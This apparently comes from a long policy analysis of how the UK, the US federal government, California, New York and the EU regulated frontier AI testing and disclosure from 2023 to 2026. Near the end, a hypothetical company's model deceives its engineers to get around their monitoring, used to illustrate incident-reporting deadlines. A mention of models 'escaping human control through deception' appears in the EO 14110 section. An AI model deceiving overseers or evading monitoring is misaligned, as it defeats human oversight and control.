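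One peer had drafted a bill to make AISI an independent body established by law, whose functions would include testing before and after release. He worried that ministers could close AISI or change its purpose overnight, since it was only a unit within a department. He was unsuccessful in the ballot that decides which peers may introduce a bill, so Parliament never considered his.

### Compulsory testing becomes an option again

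In February 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that he saw no reason to reform AISI's design. He was less definite on 8 July, when Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models. Narayan said that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

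He then gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system that any Labour minister had offered. He said Britain could already test models before release, which was what mattered. AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. To his knowledge, Britain was the only country outside the United States to have obtained such access, and it had done so without a law. He said the companies cooperated because AISI was good at its work, and since none of them was based in Britain, ministers should be careful about replacing an arrangement that worked.

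Maynard doubted that it worked so well. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee further details. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop a model's release. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download, so the country also had to make itself more resilient.

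Narayan's point about other countries is weaker than it sounds, because if hardly any government has required access by law, the lack of successful examples does not show that a law would fail. His stronger point was that a law could put at risk the access Britain already had, which he called a "very tenuous ability". But access that fragile is also a reason to want a legal right to it. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. That same week another Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A British law would have given AISI a legal claim to access from the companies, though it could not have overridden an American order to withhold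 a model.

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had privately begun work that year on making pre-release testing compulsory, a step beyond their public position, and that the work had since lapsed. If AISI or another outside body had done the testing, the plan would have returned Labour to level 4, the level of its first bill. Narayan's answers are consistent with the report but do not confirm it. He saw no need for reform in February, spoke of "ongoing conversations" in May and did not rule reform out in July, but a minister can decline to rule something out when nobody is working on it.

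The government published no such plan before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July. On 16 July, a minister told the Lords only that "we will legislate where we need to", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing was still voluntary in early August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

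### What became of the pledge

| Promise | Who made it | Position when Starmer left office |
|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the leading developers | Manifesto, June 2024 | Postponed twice, then left out of the 2026 programme |
| Ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | Manifesto, June 2024 | An offence under a 2025 law, if the person shown is an adult who has not consented |
| Report to government before training | Kyle, November 2023 | No law |
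| Safety tests with independent oversight | Kyle, November 2023 | Partly met without law, through AISI |
| All test data to government | Kyle, February 2024 | No law |
| AISI on a statutory footing | Kyle, June 2024 | No law, but not ruled out |

Labour came closest to keeping its word on independent testing. AISI tested more models than it had under the Conservatives, and its early access to Mythos shows that at least one leading company trusted it. But xAI, the maker of Grok, was not on Narayan's list of companies whose models AISI had evaluated. Kyle had argued in 2024 that a voluntary code cannot bind a company that does not join it, and his government did not solve that problem.

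Labour did not fulfil its manifesto promise of binding regulation during Starmer's premiership. It had the votes to pass a bill at any time in those two years, so opposition parties cannot explain the failure. Britain remained at level 1, where Sunak had left it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had a Labour chair and a Labour majority, and its *Guardrails for growth* found in November 2026 that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

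Ministers' public reasons for the delay changed. In June 2025 Kyle wanted a more comprehensive law, but by 2026 Narayan doubted that a law was needed. The change of ministers may explain some of this. An unnamed Labour source said the government feared driving AI companies away, which fits both the delay and the later loss of interest. Narayan's public concern about AISI's access in July 2026 was a milder version of the same fear. That fear is probably the main reason, although the evidence for it in 2025 rests on anonymous briefing.

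Labour could still keep the manifesto promise, since the next election is not due until 2029. Kyle's promise on test data looks closer to abandoned. Even the bill ministers first planned reportedly centred on access to models. In 2026 Narayan defended AISI's tests as a substitute for legal duties on the companies.

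## United States, 2023 to 2025: a federal reporting duty and its repeal

President Joe Biden, a Democrat, issued an executive order that imposed a reporting duty on companies developing powerful AI models. Three days later, Peter Kyle promised that a Labour government would impose a similar duty, making companies report before training such models. The US duty took effect in January 2024 and lasted just under a year, until Donald Trump, Biden's Republican successor, revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

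### What Biden's order required

Biden's administration had begun with voluntary commitments. By the Bletchley summit, 15 leading AI companies had made commitments on safety and transparency, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The same document announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body inside the Commerce Department.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added a legal duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, have a wide range of uses, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear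 weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

The order also applied the duty only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the Commerce Department could later change. California later adopted the same figure in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so the duty could cover some smaller, specialised models.

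Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train and how they protected the work from theft and sabotage. They had to report who held the model's weights, the internal numbers needed to copy or run it. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote guidance on testing, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

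This was level 3 on the scale. The order required companies to report the results of tests they had run but did not require them to run any, so a careless developer might have had less to report than a careful one. It also gave officials no power to stop a release. Carrier Management (2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", but the reporting duty alone could not achieve that.

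### Why Biden could act without Congress

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is best known for letting presidents put government orders ahead of other customers'. As Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Biden used only the Act's power to gather information. That power covers studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence.

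Because this authority was already in law, the Commerce Department could send developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. A new statute would have taken far longer and might not have passed. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress, only a handful of which had become law. Most of these were parts of larger packages, and they promoted research rather than restricting companies.

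In September 2024 the department proposed to turn the survey into a regular duty. Every quarter, companies would report any training run they planned for the next six months that exceeded the threshold, and would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), officials estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for a firm that can afford to train such a model. Officials also noted that the threshold was above the computation used to train all, or virtually all, existing models, so the duty would mostly apply to models still being trained or planned.

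By the order's first anniversary, companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The US AI Safety Institute had also started testing models before release, under agreements with two leading developers. These tests were voluntary (level 1), while the reporting was mandatory. The reports were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had learned anything important from them or acted on it.

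The quarterly rule was still only a proposal a few days before the presidential election of November 2024.

### The platforms of 2024

Trump had opposed the order almost from the start, promising at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel it on "Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) also promised repeal in its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and arguing that it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. The platform did not mention tests or reports.

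Democrats approved their platform on 19 August. In *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety laws, welcomed the platform's promise to invest in the AI Safety Institute but complained that most of its AI policies had no means of enforcement. According to GZERO Media, the platform also called in general terms for regulation to keep up with innovation.

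| Subject | Republican platform, July 2024 | Democratic platform, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Repeal | Credit for the testing standards that Biden had requested from NIST |
| AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned | Invest in it, to develop guidelines and ways of evaluating dangerous abilities |
| New legal duty to test or disclose | None | None specified |
| Other AI promises | Development based on "Free Speech and Human Flourishing" | A ban on AI voice impersonation, and a say for workers in how employers use AI |

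The Democrats were thus promising less than Biden's government was already doing. His reporting duty was at level 3, while the platform's specific promises on frontier models were at level 1. Four Democratic senators, including Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, had accepted the need for compulsory evaluations by outsiders, but the party as a whole had not, and it did not promise to put Biden's duty into a statute. Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the candidate, would probably have kept the duty if she had won, but its survival would still have depended on who was president.

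The Republican promise was unusually easy to check and to keep because it needed only a president's signature. Voters probably gave it little thought. That summer, Fortune (2024) reported that AI was a popular subject but not yet a top concern for voters.

### The repeal and what replaced it

Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, which was number 59 on the list. It described the previous administration's practices as unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical, but included no reason specific to AI.

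Three days later Trump signed a replacement. It made American "dominance" in AI the government's aim and called for systems free from ideological bias. The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim (Federal Register, 2025). Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The new order did not require developers to test their models or disclose anything about them.

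The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* explains that much of it concerned growth, including faster permits for data centres and a larger electricity grid. The plan also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and gave the leading role to the former AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed CAISI that June.

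CAISI's tests were still voluntary, so the repeal returned federal policy from level 3 to level 1, the same level as Britain. The government kept its testers but could no longer legally require companies to report their own test results and training plans. Trump could have restored that requirement at any time, because he had revoked Biden's order but not the law it relied on.

### The case for repeal and the case against it

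Critics had attacked the order's legal basis before the first reports were due. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said there was no national emergency on AI and that the Defense Production Act was not made for this purpose, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Rounds was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer at the time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Washington Examiner that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree" (*GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

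Mehra makes the legal case in most detail. Presidents have mainly used the Act to secure supplies, from minerals in the Korean War to ventilators in the pandemic, and she argues that its power to demand information is meant to support that use. The reports Biden required looked to her more like preparation for future regulation. She adds that courts now expect clear permission from Congress before the government claims a power of great economic or political importance.

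Mehra's argument about the history of the Act is reasonable, but she is less convincing on the aims of the reporting duty. She ties it to concerns such as bias, fraud and the labelling of AI content, which come from the opening sections of Biden's order. The section that created the duty refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and it lists tests for risks such as biological weapons and software flaws. Mehra herself thinks courts would probably accept an order from Trump that made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, the legal problem was largely in the drafting, and Trump could have solved it by rewriting the section. He revoked Biden's order before any court had ruled on it.

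There is little evidence that the reporting duty hindered innovation. It covered at most 15 large companies, and the official estimate of the work involved was small. Mehra warns of high compliance costs and delayed products but concedes that she has no specific figures, and reports that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order. The reference to left-wing ideas better fits other parts of the order, such as those on equity and civil rights, which Trump could have removed while keeping the reporting duty.

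A better argument for repeal is that reporting might have been the first step towards licensing. Opponents of licensing have a reason to resist early, before officials have the staff and data to run it. But this is an objection to what a later government might do with the reports. It has to be weighed against the government's loss in 2025 of advance notice of the most powerful models and of the right to see the test results of companies that had signed no agreement.

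The duty was modest, which weakens the case against repeal. It did not compel tests or let officials block a dangerous model, and because the reports were secret, nobody outside government can point to a harm they prevented. The duty's defenders can still argue that such information is hard to replace, and Trump's own administration was asking developers for some of it again by 2026.

Republican objections to the Defense Production Act did not last either. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant the Act's power to compel production, which is far more coercive than the reporting duty Republicans had called overreach.

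### The attempt to override the states

With the federal duty gone, the only American laws that could bind frontier developers specifically were state laws. Republican leaders then tried to stop the states as well. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Under Senate rules, this type of budget bill needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

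Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, led the Senate effort to ban states from regulating AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after what TIME's *How Trump’s Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party* calls "last-hour jockeying". Cruz had negotiated a shorter ban with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she withdrew her support, and he then voted for removal himself. The margin therefore exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because its supporters knew they had lost by the time they voted.

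Cruz and the White House tried again late in 2025, seeking a pause on state AI laws in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban* found little support for the idea, especially without a national standard to replace the state laws. The House passed the defence bill in December without the pause, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

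Trump then acted without Congress, as Biden had done. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he argued that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that the states were preventing this. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, The American Conservative reported. It also allowed the administration to withhold some federal grants from states whose laws conflicted with its policy.

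A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on judges, agencies and Congress. Lawyers doubted that the agencies had the necessary powers. Axios noted that Congress had never authorised the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to override state AI laws in this way, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has historically dealt with telecoms. Thierer's criticism of Biden could now be made of Trump as well.

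The December order told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Trump had abolished one federal reporting duty eleven months earlier, and his administration was now considering another. The order did not settle how strict the standard would be. It could have reached level 2 or 3 on the scale, or been weak enough to leave developers with fewer duties than the states imposed.

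The order also asked for a draft law to create a single national framework. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or how states themselves buy and use AI. These exceptions did not cover rules on frontier models, such as California's SB 53 and the bill then awaiting the governor's signature in New York. However, the example Trump criticised was a different kind of law, which The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) describes as a Colorado measure against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

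### Republicans who broke ranks

Democrats generally opposed preemption, while Republicans were divided. Michigan Public (2025) described one Republican faction, including Trump, that welcomed the support of technology billionaires and another that distrusted them. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump’s AI Executive Order Triggers Concern* named Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia among the critics.

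They had different reasons. State officials had their own powers to defend. Tim Griffin, the Republican attorney general of Arkansas, told TIME that he did not want to kill the goose that laid the golden egg, but that "we also need to make sure the goose doesn't attack us". Rounds said states were acting because Congress had been so slow. He wanted a federal law, which was consistent with his 2024 objection to Biden's order.

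Populists close to Trump's movement distrusted the AI companies. Joe Allen, who covers AI on Steve Bannon's podcast, warned that Republicans would "get wrecked" if they handed the future to men such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He praised two alternative orders that he said were circulating inside the administration. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that one centred on "human flourishing". The phrase was in the party's 2024 platform and in Trump's order of January 2025, so these critics could say they were holding him to his own words.

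Most of these Republicans were defending states' right to regulate, which is different from wanting the federal government to test frontier models. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted both. "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though," he told Semafor for its article *AI regulation delays plague Congress*. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal had already introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy.

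The bill used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations. A developer above it would have had to take part in the programme and, on request, give officials materials such as the model's code, training data and weights. Deploying a model without complying would have cost at least $1 million a day. That puts the bill at level 4, one level above the duty Trump had repealed. A company that complied could still have released a model that tested badly. The department would also have had to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

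The two senators' bill did not commit either party, and the Senate had not voted on it by the end of 2025. But Hawley, a Republican, had backed a stricter rule than the Democrats had proposed to voters in 2024. Populists' distrust of large technology companies, which some Democrats shared, seems to explain his position better than party alone.

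## California and New York, 2024 to 2026: Democratic legislatures and Democratic governors

California and New York make it easier to see how much party matters, because Democrats controlled both legislative chambers and the governor's office in each state. Legislators in both states passed bills restricting what frontier developers could release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it.

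### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, and some expensive modified versions of them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave developers duties before training, before release and after release.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown had to stop training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed.

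Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not legally release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

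Within 30 days of release, a senior executive had to send the state attorney general a signed statement that included the outcome of the assessment. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The developer would have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. This was the closest the bill came to level 5, government power to stop a release. Officials could not have blocked a model without persuading a judge that the developer was breaking the law.

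Wiener told a reporter that people had a "history with technology of waiting for harms to happen", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported him, and so did the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill and said after the veto that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

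All four sponsors of SB 1047 were Democrats, and Republicans mostly did not support it. In a Senate committee in May 2024, five Democrats voted for the bill and two Republicans did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows eight Democrats in favour and three Republicans absent in an Assembly committee. The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

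The vote did not split entirely along party lines. FastDemocracy (2024) lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the bill's Assembly supporters. Democrats held more than 60 of the 80 Assembly seats, so more than a dozen Democrats must have opposed the bill or not voted. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 Assembly votes, six more than the bill had received.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting,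 and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, but that is a reason to extend a bill rather than veto it. The law he signed a year later has the same threshold, exempts smaller companies from most of its duties and also ignores where a model is used, so his objections about the threshold and about use cannot explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. His request for better evidence is more convincing, because he acted on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto he announced he had enlisted experts to advise the state. He may also have been thinking of the industry, since he noted early in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

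### SB 53: disclosure in place of safeguards

The experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, reported in June 2025. Wiener built SB 53 partly on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

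| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Testing | Assess each model before release and keep records that others could replicate | Publish a framework describing how the company assesses catastrophic risk |
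| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; ability to shut down | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Release | Illegal if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed once the company publishes a transparency report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
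| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

Both bills reach levels 2 and 3 on the scale of obligation, but SB 53 dropped the general duty to make models reasonably safe. It does require a company to follow its own framework, so a company that promises not to release a model that fails a certain test can be fined for releasing it. As a result, cautious companies have stronger obligations than careless ones, and every company has a reason to promise little.

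SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law requires a report on the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required one if the theft raised the risk of critical harm.

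The whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who sues over retaliation first has to show that speaking up contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

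Legislators weakened SB 53 before it reached Newsom. The analysis for the California State Assembly lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. These changes removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. The final Senate vote was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An earlier version had passed the Senate 37–0.

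Anthropic supported SB 53, along with the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and many AI safety groups. The company said the bill would write into law what it and other leading developers already did, and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That is a good argument for making existing practices compulsory, although codifying them also meant that the law required little new of Anthropic, its main corporate supporter.

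The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct mistakes before any fine, and objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error. They also argued that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's experts had also warned against such thresholds in their report, but the law kept one.

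### What Hochul changed in New York

The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was closer to SB 1047. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the act. Its Senate sponsors included one Republican, Tony Palumbo, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

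New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. That is weaker than level 5 because the company would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

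Hochul could change the RAISE Act without vetoing it because New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it soon afterwards. The New York Law Journal (2025) notes that she has used this method actively. She reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). City & State (2025) reported that the two sides seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won some provisions back.

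New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's AI safety bill on 19 December 2025, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She wrote that day that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She signed the amendments to the bill on 27 March 2026.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
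|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Illegal | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists the fines in the bill as passed, and the text published by the New York State Senate contains the amended terms. The stricter version seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendments postponed everything, since 90 days from Hochul's signature was 19 March 2026. According to MultiState, the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts.

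Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a company could not be sure what risks a court would consider unreasonable. But Hochul could have asked legislators to define the term or let the new office define it, whereas removing the ban made the law easier to follow by reducing what it required.

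Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for changes. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York City technology companies, thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce conflicting state rules.

New York's act goes further in substance than SB 53, though the New York Law Journal judged that it does not. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 12 days shorter, and its fine for repeated violations is three times as high. The new office, which large developers must pay for, can write rules and consider extra reporting or publication requirements without returning to the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

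### Governors and legislators of the same party

In Britain, Labour softened its position after entering government, and the passage of time could explain some of that change. In California and New York, Democratic legislators and governors disagreed about the same bills in the same months, so neither time nor party explains the disagreement well. The difference between their jobs probably explains it better. Voters hold a governor responsible for the whole state's economy, including any company that leaves. A legislator can vote for a strict bill knowing that the governor may soften it.

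Two governors are a small sample, though, and both had a large technology industry to protect. The difference between legislators and governors was also less clear in California, where legislators cut back SB 53 before it reached Newsom, perhaps because they expected another veto. Both governors still signed binding rules when the federal government and Britain had none for frontier developers. Holding executive office seems to have made these Democrats want a weaker law, but they still wanted one.

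### What one company would have to disclose

Alder, a hypothetical company, has revenue of $800 million in 2026 and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It releases the model in both states on 1 March 2027, when both laws will apply, and also uses it internally. On 10 April its engineers discover that the model has deceived them to get around their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so it counts as a critical safety incident even though nobody has been hurt.

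| What Alder must disclose | To whom | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Once Alder qualifies as a large developer; reviewed yearly | The same |
| Transparency report, with a summary of risk assessments and their results | The public | By 1 March | By 1 March |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State office, in confidence | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule Alder chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
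| The incident of 10 April | State office, in confidence | By 25 April | By 13 April |
| Owners and contact details | State office | Not required | Before operating in the state, then at least every two years |

If Alder's revenue were $300 million, it would have to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It would still have to report the incident, but neither law sets a fine for a company of that size if it doesn't. SB 1047 would have applied regardless of revenue if training had cost more than $100 million. Alder would then have had to send the attorney general its signed statement by 31 March and the incident report by 13 April.

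### Results by December 2026

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center now accepts incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot obtain them through records requests. The law also requires companies to publish frameworks, but several leading companies had already done so, which makes the law's effect on them hard to measure.

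Only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. California and New York may both let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

California's first official summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will combine the reports and leave out company names. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by the same day, and it has invited comments on the law's definitions through its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's duties also begin that day, and its new office will publish its first annual report a year later.

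## The European Union, 2023 to 2026: party groups, national governments and the AI Act

The European Union passed binding rules for frontier developers before California or New York did, and its rules go further. The AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2026 the EU has had the power to fine these developers and take a model off the market.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and both the European Parliament and the Council must approve them. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) sit in cross-border party groups. Germany's Christian Democrats (CDU), for example, belong to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and President Emmanuel Macron's party belongs to the liberal Renew Europe. In the Council, ministers vote on behalf of national governments, which are often coalitions. A party can therefore support a rule in the Parliament while its ministers resist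 it in the Council.

### The dispute of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated uses of AI, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament added duties for foundation models, then the usual name for large general-purpose models. It approved its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote*.

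Parliament and Council negotiators were making progress on a tiered system, with stricter rules for more powerful models, when Germany, France and Italy turned against it in November 2023. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn made under pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the whole Act. The best known of these companies were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

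In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv (2023), which had seen the paper, reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Despite the word "mandatory", the proposal is level 1 on the scale of obligation, because nobody could have enforced the codes.

These were the main parties in power in the three countries:

| Country | Main governing parties, November 2023 | Their groups in the Parliament |
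|---|---|---|
| Germany | Social Democrats (SPD), Greens, Free Democrats (FDP) | Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Greens/EFA, Renew |
| France | Macron's Renaissance and its centrist allies | Renew |
| Italy | Brothers of Italy, League, Forza Italia | European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Identity and Democracy, EPP |

All three governments were in office in December 2022, when the Council agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should eventually apply to general-purpose systems. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the German parties had also supported the AI Act but opposed advance regulation that would hold back innovation. The SPD and the Greens could cite the agreement in favour of a binding law, and the FDP could cite it in favour of a lighter one. It predated ChatGPT, so it did not settle how to treat foundation models.

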